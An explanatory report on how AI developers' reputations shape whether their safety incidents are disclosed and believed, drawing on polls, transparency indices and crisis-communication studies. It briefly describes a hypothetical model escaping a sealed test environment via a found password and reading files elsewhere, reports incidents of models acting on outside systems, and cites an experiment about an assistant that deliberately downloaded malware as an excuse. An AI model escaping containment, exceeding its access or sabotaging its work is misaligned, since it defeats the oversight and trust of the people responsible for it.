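# How an AI developer's reputation affects whether safety incidents are disclosed and believed

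## What a developer's credibility consists of, and why disclosure depends on it

An AI developer, or lab, is a company that builds and releases advanced AI models. Its credibility is how much an audience believes a particular statement because the company made it. Developers test their models in private, so much of what outsiders learn about failures in those tests comes from the developers.

Suppose a company announces that one of its models misbehaved during an internal test. The company says its engineers had confined the model to a sealed computer environment, but the model found a password, got out and read files on another machine. No outsider watched the test. The company holds the logs and has not released the model, so outsiders can't run the test again. How readers interpret the announcement will depend on what they already thought of the company. A reader who thinks well of it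 may take the announcement as a sign of honesty, while someone who thinks badly of it may see carelessness, or a boast about how capable the model is.

### Reputation, credibility and trust

Reputation is what an audience expects of a company, before any particular announcement, because of its past conduct and statements. Credibility applies to one statement at a time. Trust is the willingness to rely on the company without checking, for instance by handing it private data. The three can change in different directions, since a person may fully believe the company's account of an escaped model and trust the company less because of it.

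Reputation has two parts that matter here. A reputation for competence means people think the developer can do the job, and a reputation for integrity means they think it is honest. The escape in the example hurts the company's reputation for competence, while the prompt announcement may help its reputation for integrity. A company that contained its model and then lied about having run the test would be in the opposite position.

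A safety incident is an event in which an AI system or the company's handling of it caused or nearly caused harm. The public may learn of one in a few ways. The company may admit it, and while the company knows more than anyone else about what happened, it also has the most to gain from slanting the account. An insider, such as an employee or former employee, may accuse the company. Insiders have usually seen part of the evidence, often cannot show it, and may have a grievance or a job to lose. An outsider, such as a journalist, a rival or an anonymous account, may also accuse the company, and may be working from inference. An outsider's claim can be unproven, meaning nobody has settled whether it is true, or fabricated, meaning someone has shown that its author invented it. A company under attack has an interest in blurring this distinction.

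### Weighing a claim

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a belief in the light of evidence, has a simple form if one writes probabilities as odds. (A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4.) It runs:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how probable the claim seemed before the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the evidence is a statement, so the ratio depends on who makes it and how they behave both when they have something to report and when they don't.

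A developer's reputation therefore affects a reader's judgment of a possible incident in two ways. A reputation for sloppy engineering raises the prior odds that an incident happened, and a reputation for honesty or dishonesty changes how much weight the company's statements about it carry. When someone accuses the company, the accuser's reputation sets much of the accusation's weight, while the company's reputation still affects the prior odds. A later section works through that case with numbers. The prior odds and the weight given to statements should rest on separate evidence, but a reader who dislikes a company can easily count that dislike twice, by both expecting incidents and discounting every denial because of it.

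In a hypothetical example, three companies each have a 20% chance of having had an incident in a given period. They differ only in their habits, which the public knows.

| Company's habit | Announces an incident if there was one | Announces one if there was none | Belief in an incident after an announcement | Belief in an incident after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 90% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
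| Secretive | 30% | 1% | 88% | 15% |
| Given to exaggeration | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3% |

People tend to believe the secretive company when it admits something, because they see little reason for it to invent bad news. But when it stays silent, their estimate that an incident has occurred falls only from 20% to 15%. If a company exaggerates, its audience stops taking its admissions at face value. Real audiences do not know these habits and have to guess them from what they have heard about the company. Pollsters have tried to measure what people have heard and how far they have formed a view.

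### What polls of trust measure

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) provides the best documented recent figures on public confidence in the AI industry as a whole. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 U.S. adults how much confidence they had in U.S. companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". The answers were "not too much" for 38% and "none" for 21%, a combined 59% that matched the total in August 2024. Another 25% said "some", and only 8% chose one of the top two answers. The margin of error is 1.6 percentage points. Confidence that the U.S. government could regulate AI effectively was lower, with 67% in the two bottom categories.

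Later polls found more distrust, though they asked about other things. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published at the end of September, found that 74% of Americans had "not so much" trust or none at all in the leaders of AI companies, while 24% had some or a lot. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The rise from Pew's 59% to Quinnipiac's 74% over seven months may partly reflect a collapse in trust, but people tend to judge executives and companies differently, and the two pollsters offered different answers to choose from. Ludwig's *Key finding* (2026) reports that in November, Pew found 33% of adults had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's interest, a lower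 share than for any other group Pew asked about. That question covered the heads of all technology companies, so it is even weaker evidence about AI labs in particular.

Distrust is also less universal than American polls suggest. Most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though they think far worse of tobacco and gambling firms, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) compares net trust in ChatGPT, the share who trust it minus the share who do not, across 28 countries. It was far higher in poorer countries such as Nigeria (80.4) and India (72.5) than in the United States (18.0). Laughlin places the distrust almost entirely in the English-speaking developed world, which seems too narrow, because net trust was even lower in Sweden (10.5) and the Netherlands (10.0) than in the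 United States.

Laughlin's data are the most useful for individual companies, because Morning Consult asks the same question about every brand, which is whether people trust it "to do the right thing". The table shows answers from U.S. adults in March and April 2026. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out people with no opinion.

| Brand | Trust a lot or some | Trust not much or not at all | Don't know or no opinion | Trusting share of those with an opinion |
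|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| DeepSeek | 16% | 16% | 68% | 50% |

The fourth column is probably the most important, because it shows that nearly three quarters of Americans had no view of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 90% of 1,690 adults had heard of ChatGPT and 51% of Claude, but people can know of a product without having a view of its maker's honesty. *Focus Poll* (2026), by the consulting firm Slingshot Strategies, recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults in the spring. It reports that most of them had little to say about particular AI companies because "they don't know enough to differentiate them". When one of these companies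 admits to an incident, then, much of the audience has no opinion of that company to draw on, and presumably falls back on its opinion of the industry or of technology companies in general.

Among people who do know the companies, how they compare depends heavily on the question. In May, Axios (2026) and the polling company Harris published a ranking of the 100 most visible companies in America, with Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th. Republicans scored OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did, up from a 1-point partisan gap in 2024, while Anthropic's gap was 1 point. Yet in August about three in four young Americans told CNBC and Generation Lab that they did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). The figure for OpenAI's Sam Altman was about 70%.

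These results need not conflict. The Harris Poll let people rate only companies they said they were familiar with, on six dimensions of reputation, with a sample of around 325 for each company. The August survey asked 18- to 34-year-olds about a named person, and Laughlin finds that Gen Z is the age group that trusts AI brands least. Axios also notes that earlier in the year Anthropic refused the Trump administration's demand to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. That may have raised its standing with some of the people who had been following the news. But the refusal reflects the company's principles and politics, and is little evidence of whether it would report its own accident accurately.

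Hardly any of these questions separate competence from integrity. Laughlin comes closest, with a survey of 1,048 U.S. adults on May 6. In it, 24% agreed that U.S. AI companies are innovative and their technology impressive, about twice the share who agreed that the companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products (13%) or that their leaders are generally credible and trustworthy (12%). A third agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks. People who did not endorse a statement did not necessarily reject it, so the 13% does not mean that 87% think the companies are hiding something. The survey predates the incidents that came to light that summer, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models acted on outside systems.

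### What the indices measure

Two regular scorecards rely on documents and expert judgement instead of public opinion. One of them, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, covers what developers publish about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Its researchers check 100 yes-or-no items, such as whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for data labour. In the first edition, in October 2023, ten developers averaged 37 points out of 100, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, covers 13 companies, and companies scored worse than in the previous one. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, since the researchers revised the indicators and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency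 Index* (2025), set a higher standard for several of them.

The index rewards publishing, but a company can publish routine documentation freely and still be evasive about an accident. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted transparency reports on their own models, while the index team prepared the reports for six others, including Anthropic and xAI. Several newer generations have since replaced the models assessed, which included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

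The wider scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Institute staff gathered public material and companies' survey answers up to June 3, covering nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven outside reviewers graded each company in six domains, and the published grade is the average of their grades. Anthropic received a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4), OpenAI a C (2.28), Google DeepMind a C (2.01) and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. In Information Sharing, the domain closest to candour, Anthropic received a B+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B-. Public trust follows a quite different order. As many people trust Meta's AI brand as trust Google's Gemini, and more than twice as many as trust Anthropic.

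Some of the reviewers lead advocacy groups or have long argued for stricter control of AI, and each could decide how to weight the evidence, so a reader who doubts their outlook has reason to discount the exact grades. Their written findings are more relevant to credibility. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some of the companies explain the change by making a pause depend on what competitors do. That reason is understandable, since a pause by one company alone may achieve little. But a company that has revised a promise has shown the audience that its promises can change, and the reviewers advised Anthropic to "restore credibility of commitments". The reviewers consider stated commitments a poor guide to actual safety practice. They wrote that reassuring public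 statements by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation.

However, keeping a promise and telling the truth about an accident are different tests of integrity, and a company could pass only one. Anyone can see when a company changes a public pledge, but an accident inside a laboratory may leave no public trace. To measure honesty in a crisis, someone would have to compare what a company first said with what independent investigators later established, over enough incidents to distinguish a habit from a one-off. None of the polls or indices does this, and no poll could, because respondents do not know what investigators established.

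The information needed for such a comparison may also be getting harder for the public to see. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations by a nonprofit coalition that includes AI companies, observes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly have developers disclose information privately. Officials who receive those disclosures can check a company's public account against its private one, but everyone else has only the public account and their existing opinion of the company to go on.

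## When a good reputation protects a company in a crisis and when it makes the damage worse

Researchers in crisis communication have found that a good reputation can protect a company in a crisis or make the damage worse. Sometimes people treat a well-regarded company more gently (the halo effect), and sometimes they punish it more heavily because it failed at the very thing they admired (an expectation violation). A bad reputation, or a record of past crises, makes new blame stick more easily (the Velcro effect). Most of the evidence comes from cars, oil, medicines, government benefits and fictional companies, and almost none of it involves AI developers.

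### How people decide whom to blame

Much of this research builds on situational crisis communication theory, which the communication scholar Coombs originated. The theory starts from the idea that "People attribute causes to events" (Coombs, 2013, *How Theory Informs Practice*). When something bad and unexpected happens, people look for whoever could have prevented it. They tend to feel sympathy if they find nobody, but if they find someone, they become angry and may stop buying from the company or speak badly of it to others.

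The theory first sorts crises into three groups by how much control the company is judged to have had. The AI examples in the table are invented.

| How people see the event | Examples from the theory | A possible AI equivalent | Responsibility people assign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misfortune | Natural disaster, product tampering, false rumour | Thieves steal a model despite good security | Very little |
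| Accident | Technical failure of equipment or of a product | A model exploits a flaw that nobody knew of in the software confining it | Some |
| Preventable failure | Human error, deliberate misconduct | Engineers leave a working password within the model's reach | A great deal |

Human error is in the same group as deliberate misconduct, so a careless setting counts as preventable even if nobody meant harm. In all three AI examples a model ends up outside the company's control, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the accident from the preventable failure.

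People then adjust their judgement according to whether the company has had similar crises before and how well it has treated people in general. A bad record of either kind moves the event down a row in the table, so that a misfortune does as much damage as an accident normally would, and an accident as much as a preventable failure. A bad record also lowers people's opinion of the company directly, on top of the extra blame. Coombs calls this the Velcro effect, and experiments in the early 2000s supported it.

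The last step is the company's response, which the theory says should concede more as the threat to the company's reputation grows. It advises companies to deny a false rumour, explain an accident, and apologise or compensate after a preventable failure. Coombs's list of common traps includes a full apology for a minor crisis, because people may conclude that something worse happened. It also includes denial, because the damage is greater if the company is later found to bear any responsibility.

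Credibility also affects the first step. After an accident, the company and its critics often explain it differently. For example, the company may blame an unforeseeable fault while its critics blame negligence. People tend to accept the explanation from the source they find more credible. When only the developer saw its own tests, its credibility may therefore determine which row of the table an incident falls into.

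### Evidence for a halo

In the theory, a bad record adds blame but a good one brings little relief, and Coombs's 2013 slides describe positives as "of limited value (no real halo)". Yet Coombs and Holladay (2006), in *Unpacking the halo effect*, had produced a halo, which other researchers had mostly failed to do. They ran two studies to test whether a favourable reputation could protect an organisation in a crisis, and how. People might give a well-regarded organisation the benefit of the doubt and hold it less responsible, or the reputation might act as a shield, so that people hold the organisation just as responsible but their opinion of it falls less. The halo appeared only for organisations with very favourable reputations, and the results fitted the shield better than the benefit of the doubt.

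If that is right, a good reputation helps a company less than its managers might hope. Its admirers go on admiring it while accepting that it was at fault, and its reputation doesn't make them more likely to believe that the accident was unavoidable.

Blame and reputation also changed separately after the BP oil spill of 2010. In the second part of a study of that crisis, *The Role of Prior Expectancies and Relational Satisfaction in Crisis*, Kim (2014) gave 149 American students either one of four statements attributed to BP or no statement, and measured their views on seven-point scales before and after. A statement that played down the spill lowered the blame score from 5.61 to 4.98 but left BP's reputation score almost unchanged, at 3.59 against 3.58. A statement about the clean-up and BP's $20 billion pledge raised the reputation score from 3.25 to 3.83, while blame fell only from 5.68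 to 5.45. Statements about BP's scholarships and its expertise in energy, neither of which mentioned the spill, improved its reputation almost as much. The figures are imprecise because only about 30 students read each statement, but a company can evidently improve its reputation somewhat without persuading people that it was less at fault.

A halo may also work in a third way, by making the event seem less bad. Tyler Page and Carolyn Lin tested this in *A goodwill shield for crisis communication* (2025). According to UConn Today's *When Navigating a Timeline Full of Crises*, 406 people recruited online read about an invented drug company. In one version it had brought COVID vaccines to under-served communities, in another it had a history of contaminated groundwater around one of its sites, and in a third it had done nothing notable. Everyone then read that the company had sold baby powder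 containing cancer-causing ingredients for decades. The better people thought of the company's earlier conduct, the more virtuous they judged it to be and the less offensive they found the baby powder story.

In Page and Lin's experiment, a better reputation reduced the damage the crisis did. They also expected, but did not find, the effect that public relations advisers often describe by comparing a good reputation to money in the bank: a crisis takes the same amount from every company, so the one with the most savings has the most left.

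Page and Lin related people's opinion of the company's past to their reaction across all three versions, so some of the relationship may come from people who had read about the groundwater and judged the baby powder more harshly because of it. That would be the Velcro effect again, and we would learn little from it about how much the vaccines helped. Page told UConn Today that research in the field keeps finding that "if you do the right thing, you will benefit financially". The history of the American car industry makes that look too simple.

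### Why admired carmakers paid more for recalls

When a company recalls a product, it publicly admits a defect. In *The Liability of Good Reputation*, Rhee and Haunschild (2006) tested two predictions using U.S. car recalls from 1975 to 1999. A good reputation might protect a carmaker because reputations change slowly, or it might make the damage worse because buyers expect fewer defects and a recall surprises them more. The data favoured the second prediction. Carmakers with good reputations suffered a larger market penalty for their recalls.

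This is probably the most useful evidence in the field because it covers 25 years of real products and real buyers, whereas most of the halo experiments asked people to react to a story about a company they had first heard of minutes earlier. However, it covers only one industry and one kind of reputation. In a later study of the same industry and years, *Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?*, Rhee (2009) measured reputation by consumers' past ratings of each maker's quality, a kind of reputation that a recall directly contradicts.

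*The Liability of Good Reputation* found that the penalty was smaller for carmakers with few equally reputable rivals. A buyer who loses faith in an admired maker has less reason to switch if the alternatives all have worse reputations. Specialised makers also lost less than those selling every sort of car, perhaps because their buyers wanted something particular that the recall didn't affect.

Some of the conflict with the halo experiments comes from what researchers choose to measure. Suppose that an admired company scores 80 out of 100 for reputation, an ordinary one scores 50, and both have the same failure. With invented numbers, the possible patterns look like this:

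| Pattern | Admired company | Ordinary company |
|---|---|---|
| Halo | Falls from 80 to 70 | Falls from 50 to 30 |
| Money in the bank | Falls from 80 to 60 | Falls from 50 to 30 |
| Expectation violation | Falls from 80 to 45 | Falls from 50 to 30 |

The admired company has the higher score after the crisis in all three cases, but it loses more in the last one. Whether its good reputation helped or hurt in that case depends on whether one compares final scores or losses. Rhee and Haunschild's finding is about losses, so it does not mean that an admired carmaker would have been better off with a worse reputation.

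A maker's reputation may also affect how many defects it has. Rhee found that makers with either strong or weak reputations for quality were better at reducing their defects than those in the middle. The proposed explanation is that makers with poor reputations see a problem to fix, while makers with good ones have a high standard to keep up. But Rhee measured defects by counting recalls, and a low count can mean either that a maker had few defects or that it was slow to admit them.

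A company and its product can also have different reputations. Majid and Rhee (2018) found in *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls* that the two can have contrasting effects when a new product is defective. AI developers and their products often have separate reputations. For example, many more Americans have heard of Claude than have an opinion of Anthropic.

### Certainty, expectations and goodwill

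How firmly people hold their opinion of a company seems to matter as much as how favourable it is. Tao (2017), in *How consumers’ pre-crisis associations and attitude certainty impact their responses*, ran two experiments with 200 people each. Participants read about a laptop company, along with a message about the information's credibility that made them more or less sure of what they learned. They then read an article praising either the company's products or its social responsibility. They rated the company before and after reading a news report of a crisis.

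People who were sure of their good opinion of a company mentally argued against the bad news, and their opinion fell less. This protection was stronger when the crisis concerned what they had admired, such as when a company with excellent laptops had a problem with its laptops. For people who were unsure, the good opinion backfired, because they saw the crisis as a direct violation of their expectations.

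The second experiment used companies with poor records. People who were sure of their bad opinion lowered it further when the crisis matched the company's known weakness, as the Velcro effect predicts. People who were unsure hardly changed their minds, since the crisis was roughly what they had expected. The Velcro effect may therefore depend on people already feeling that they know the company well. However, the experiment combined two levels of certainty, two kinds of record and two kinds of crisis, so each of the eight groups had only about 25 people if Tao spread them evenly.

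Kim's study of the BP spill distinguishes between expecting a company to behave well and being happy with it. In the first part, 207 students answered questions about how they had seen BP before the spill, and a statistical model related their answers to how badly they felt about the spill. BP had promoted itself as environmentally responsible, and students who had expected it to behave responsibly felt worse about the spill (a standardised coefficient of .21), as did those with higher expectations of companies in general (.27). Students who had been satisfied with BP as customers felt much less negative about the spill (−.55). This last figure means that a student one standard deviation more satisfied than another felt about half a standard deviation less negative, with the other factors held constant. Students who felt worse also blamed BP more and rated its reputation lower.

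The weak point of Kim's study is that it relies on memory. A year after engineers had stopped the leak, Kim asked students how they had felt about BP before the spill, and a student who was furious with BP by then could easily have forgotten ever liking it. That would make past satisfaction look more protective than it was. Remembered expectations could be biased too, because people angry with a company may say they had expected better of it.

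*Well Known or Well Liked?*, a study of companies' value at the onset of crises, supports the same conclusion without relying on people's memories. Companies that people generally liked were somewhat protected from losing value, especially when people assigned them little responsibility for the crisis. The protection was weaker for better-known companies.

These results suggest that people react less harshly to a failure if they like the company or have had good dealings with it. They react more harshly if the company fails on a particular quality they expected of it, unless they are so sure of their opinion that they explain the failure away. This would account for the carmakers, which were known for the quality that a recall disproves. It would also account for Page and Lin's drug company, which had shown goodwill by distributing vaccines and had made no special promise about baby powder.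 It fits the halo that Coombs and Holladay found only if the people who thought very highly of an organisation were also surer of their opinion, which is plausible but a guess.

### How blame spreads from one AI system to others

Blame for an AI failure can also fall on systems that had nothing to do with it. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 experiments with 3,724 people to see how far the public generalises from one failure. In the first, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose weekly hours of home care the state had cut from 56 to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The table shows average ratings from this and two other experiments.

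| What people read about | Another algorithm will make mistakes | Another person will make mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Home care in Arkansas (205 people) | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| A British benefits system (300 people, representative of the U.S.) | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Unemployment benefits in Michigan (403 people, split over this row and the next) | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same, with a note that the systems or staff in different states have little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

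The gaps in the first three rows are moderate, at about half a point to a point. Everyone in these experiments read about a failure, so there is no baseline for ordinary distrust of algorithms. But the last row suggests that the gap is more than ordinary distrust, which should have persisted despite the note. Longoni and colleagues conclude that people think of algorithms as much alike and therefore treat a failure in one as information about the rest. The gap also disappeared when people heard that a human would make the final decision. The rating for a second algorithm was 4.30 with human oversight and 5.39 without it.

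Another of their experiments compared algorithms, people and brands. Participants read about the same error, made by one of the three, and then rated the chance that another of the same kind would fail. The ratings were 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. Those who read about a brand mostly assumed that humans had made the decision. So how much the public suspects rival developers after an incident may depend on whether it attributes the incident to a machine or to a company.

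Longoni and colleagues mention earlier research on brand scandals, in which people judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had. Developers therefore have an incentive to stress how surprising their model's behaviour was, because doing so might spare them some blame, even though it might also make people more suspicious of every other company's models. This may work less well for a developer than for a shop or a bank that only uses the model. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 513 people blamed an AI less than a human or a corporation for harmful decisions. The researchers who ran it argued that people look for a human to hold responsible instead, such as the AI's creator.

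Manoli and colleagues' own experiments concern moral judgements. In the first, 720 people read about an assistant that deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. This lowered their moral opinion of all assistants of the same kind, with no significant difference between chatbots and humans. In the second, 684 people read about an assistant named Ezal and answered questions about AIs or humans in general. Ezal's conduct still counted against all AIs when Ezal was an AI, but it did not count against humanity when Ezal was human. The comparison is a little unfair, since the participants were all human and had a lifetime of evidence about other humans. It is still relevant to AI developers, because a system that deliberately works against the people it serves is the kind of failure that worries them most.

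In *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, Wang and Laufer (2025) explain that a crisis spreads from one company to another under two conditions. The first company has to bring the other to mind, which happens more easily if they share an industry, a home country or a way of presenting themselves. The failure also has to look like a sign of something wrong with the whole group. They note that companies which build their image on trust or transparency are more likely to seem alike, so two developers that both advertise their caution may suffer for each other's mistakes. Their evidence consists of cases. In 2023, for example, after *Sports Illustrated* published AI-generated articles under made-up author profiles, other media companies that used AI, including BuzzFeed, came under scrutiny. The case shows that suspicion can spread, but not how much it harmed BuzzFeed.

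### When a developer known for safety has a safety failure

None of these researchers tested an AI developer that was known mainly for safety and then had a safety failure. Any prediction about such a company is an inference from other industries, and AI may differ. Anthropic, which received the highest grade in the AI Safety Index, is the obvious example of a developer known for safety, although its main rivals also say they take safety seriously.

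Most people may have hardly any opinion of the company before the incident. Journalists usually introduce an unfamiliar company by what it is known for, so many readers could learn from the same article that a developer promises to be careful and that one of its models got out of a test environment. Tao's unsure participants had similarly formed a good opinion only minutes earlier, and it made their reaction worse. If the same is true of these readers, a reputation for safety would do a little-known developer more harm than good with them on the day of the news.

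People who follow the field closely have firmer views, and the same incident would probably push them further apart. Those who strongly admire a company's commitment to safety would tend to explain the incident away, especially because it concerns the quality they admire, while firm critics of its safety record would take it as more proof that they were right. Neither group would learn much about what had happened.

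The effect of an incident also depends on what the developer is known for. A company may be considered safe because its models rarely cause trouble, or because it looks hard for trouble and reports what it finds. The first is a reputation for competence, and an escaped model contradicts it as a recall contradicts a reputation for well-built cars. The second is mainly a reputation for integrity, and an incident that the company finds and reports would be more or less what people expected of it. A hidden incident would contradict both. Companies have some influence over which reputation they acquire. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, reports that people blame a company more for an AI failure if it has overstated what its AI can do, and overstating how well it controls its AI probably has a similar effect.

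Longoni and colleagues cite research showing that a scandal spreads more readily from a company that is typical of its industry, so an incident at a developer known for unusual caution may do less harm to its rivals. But people may also reason that if the careful company could not contain its model, the others are unlikely to do better.

The car study suggests that a developer's loss of business customers after a safety incident would depend on the alternatives available to them. Specialising in safety would probably not protect the developer, because a narrow range of products protected the specialised carmakers, and a safety incident is a failure in the developer's own speciality. Substitutes matter more, because a customer who chose a developer for its safety record has little reason to leave if no other developer has one as good. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in the AI Safety Index was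 small, so a customer who went by those grades would have had a fairly close substitute.

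## Whether reporting its own bad news first helps a company

Researchers call it stealing thunder when a company reports its own failure before anyone else does. In experiments, this usually does the company less harm than when someone else breaks the news. It is less certain whether it also helps a company that people already admire, and an AI developer's situation differs from the experiments in ways that probably matter.

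### From the courtroom to the company

Psychologists first tested the idea on mock juries. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, had 257 students read or hear one of three versions of an assault trial. In one, nobody mentioned some damaging evidence about the defendant; in another, the prosecutor raised it; and in the third, the defence lawyer raised it first and the prosecutor then repeated it. A second study, with 148 students, used a negligence trial in which the damaging evidence concerned the plaintiff's main witness. In both trials the evidence did less harm when the side it hurt raised it first, even though jurors in the assault trial then heard it twice. Statistical analysis suggested that raising it first made that side more credible, which in turn affected the verdict.

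Lawyers who volunteer bad evidence often play it down too. *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) found that playing it down wasn't necessary, because jurors reinterpreted the evidence as less damaging on their own. But the benefit of volunteering the evidence disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the other side had used this tactic on them. AI developers have many critics who are willing to point out the same tactic when a company reports its own bad news.

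Researchers have since tested the same tactic in politics and business. *Softening the blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which people learned of a politician's scandal from the politician, learned of it from a newspaper, or heard of no scandal. Those who heard it from the politician liked him and were willing to vote for him almost as much as those who heard of no scandal. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) cites Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen's 2005 work on organisations among the studies in which a wrongdoer who spoke first fared better than one exposed by someone else.

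### Why an early admission might do less harm

One explanation is that an admission of failure surprises people. They expect a company to say whatever suits it, so they discount what it says. When the company admits something against its own interest, they conclude that it is honest. Fennis and Stroebe rely mainly on this explanation.

Another explanation is that admitting bad news makes it less interesting. According to commodity theory, people value information more when it seems scarce or secret. An exposé suggests that the company thought the facts damaging enough to hide, while an announcement removes the secrecy. Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere (2016), in *Is old news no news?*, found that after an organisation had announced its own crisis, people paid less attention to the bad publicity that followed, and the attention they did pay did less harm to the organisation's reputation.

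The company also gets to describe the event first, so critics who blame it for negligence have to argue against an account that readers already have. But an early admission seems to help even when the company doesn't try to influence how people interpret the event. In *Crisis response and crisis timing strategies, two sides of the same coin*, Claeys and Cauberghe found that an organisation that disclosed its own crisis could stick to the facts, whereas one exposed by others needed to add a further response. Coombs's advice to match the response to the threat may therefore matter most to companies that did not speak first.

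Credibility is the best-supported explanation for why reporting bad news first helps. It explained the result in the mock trials, in Claeys and Cauberghe's experiment and in Fennis and Stroebe's work. The perceived severity of the crisis is a more doubtful explanation. *How to tell the crisis* (2025), on companies that report their own violations of the law, found that the combined effect of disclosure and the company's record of social responsibility worked through how severe people thought the crisis was, and then how angry it made them. But Lee's *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that speaking first made no difference to how severe people thought a crisis was.

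### Whether the benefit depends on reputation

Fennis and Stroebe ran three experiments with Dutch students, and the results are the most relevant to companies with different reputations. In the first, 65 students read a news story about an invented drug company whose cholesterol drug caused headaches. Some read that the company had announced the side effect at a press conference, and others that a national drug agency had discovered it. The students could then order a free health check on CD-ROM from the same company. Of those who read the company's own announcement, 59% ordered it, against 13% of the others. With so few students, the true gap could be from about 25 to 65 percentage points, but even 25 would be a large effect for a change in who revealed the side effect.

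The other two experiments also varied the company's past. In one, 71 students read that a chemicals company had spilled waste into the Rhine. Older headlines on the same page reported either contented shareholders and a prize for innovation, or shareholder protests and falling profit forecasts. In the other, 74 students read that an insurer had rejected nearly all its customers' claims, including reasonable ones. The insurer had either a spotless record or the most dissatisfied customers in the market and an official warning for financial misconduct. Students rated the company's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. In the insurer experiment they also wrote down their thoughts, and coders subtracted the number of negative thoughts from the number of positive ones.

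| What the students judged | Company's reputation | Company told first | Outsider told first | Gain from telling first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chemicals company | Poor | 2.83 | 2.31 | +0.52 |
| Trust in the chemicals company | Good | 2.77 | 2.78 | −0.01 |
| Trust in the insurer | Poor | 2.60 | 2.30 | +0.30 |
| Trust in the insurer | Good | 3.01 | 3.16 | −0.15 |
| Thoughts about the insurer | Poor | −0.90 | −2.19 | +1.29 |
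| Thoughts about the insurer | Good | 0.00 | −0.24 | +0.24 |

Reporting bad news first raised trust in the poorly regarded companies by about one standard deviation in the chemicals experiment and a little over half of one in the insurer experiment. The extent to which the gain depended on reputation (the interaction) accounted for 7% of the variation in trust for the chemicals company and 6% for the insurer. Reporting first made the struggling chemicals company as trusted as its well-regarded version. The insurer with a record of misconduct was still trusted much less than its version with a clean record, perhaps because one honest announcement makes up for business trouble more easily than for past dishonesty.

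The finding that telling first made no difference to well-regarded companies is weaker than it sounds. Each group had only about 18 students, so the margin of error on each difference in trust is around 0.3. In the chemicals experiment, telling first could have raised trust in the well-regarded company by 0.3, as much as it did for the insurer with a poor record, and the experiment might still have missed it. Fennis and Stroebe's inference that the spill did the well-regarded company no harm is also uncertain, because nobody in the experiment read about the company without the spill. Its rating may have fallen by the same amount whoever broke the news.

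There is also something odd about the result for well-regarded companies. Suppose that honest companies admit 90% of their failures and dishonest ones 30%, and that outsiders are equally likely to expose either kind if it keeps quiet. A reader applying Bayes' rule would change their mind like this:

| Belief that the company is honest | Before the news | After the company admits the failure | After an outsider exposes it |
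|---|---|---|---|
| Well-regarded company | 80% | 92% | 36% |
| Poorly regarded company | 25% | 50% | 5% |

The admission helps the poorly regarded company more, as Fennis and Stroebe expected. But the well-regarded company loses 44 points when it is exposed, and the other loses only 20, so the well-regarded one has a strong reason to speak first. The students evidently didn't reason this way. Fennis and Stroebe suggest that a good reputation protects a company from the suspicion that it was hiding something, so the students may have assumed that the well-regarded companies hadn't known about the problem or hadn't announced it yet. Readers might be slower to assume that about an AI developer, which ran the test itself and holds the logs.

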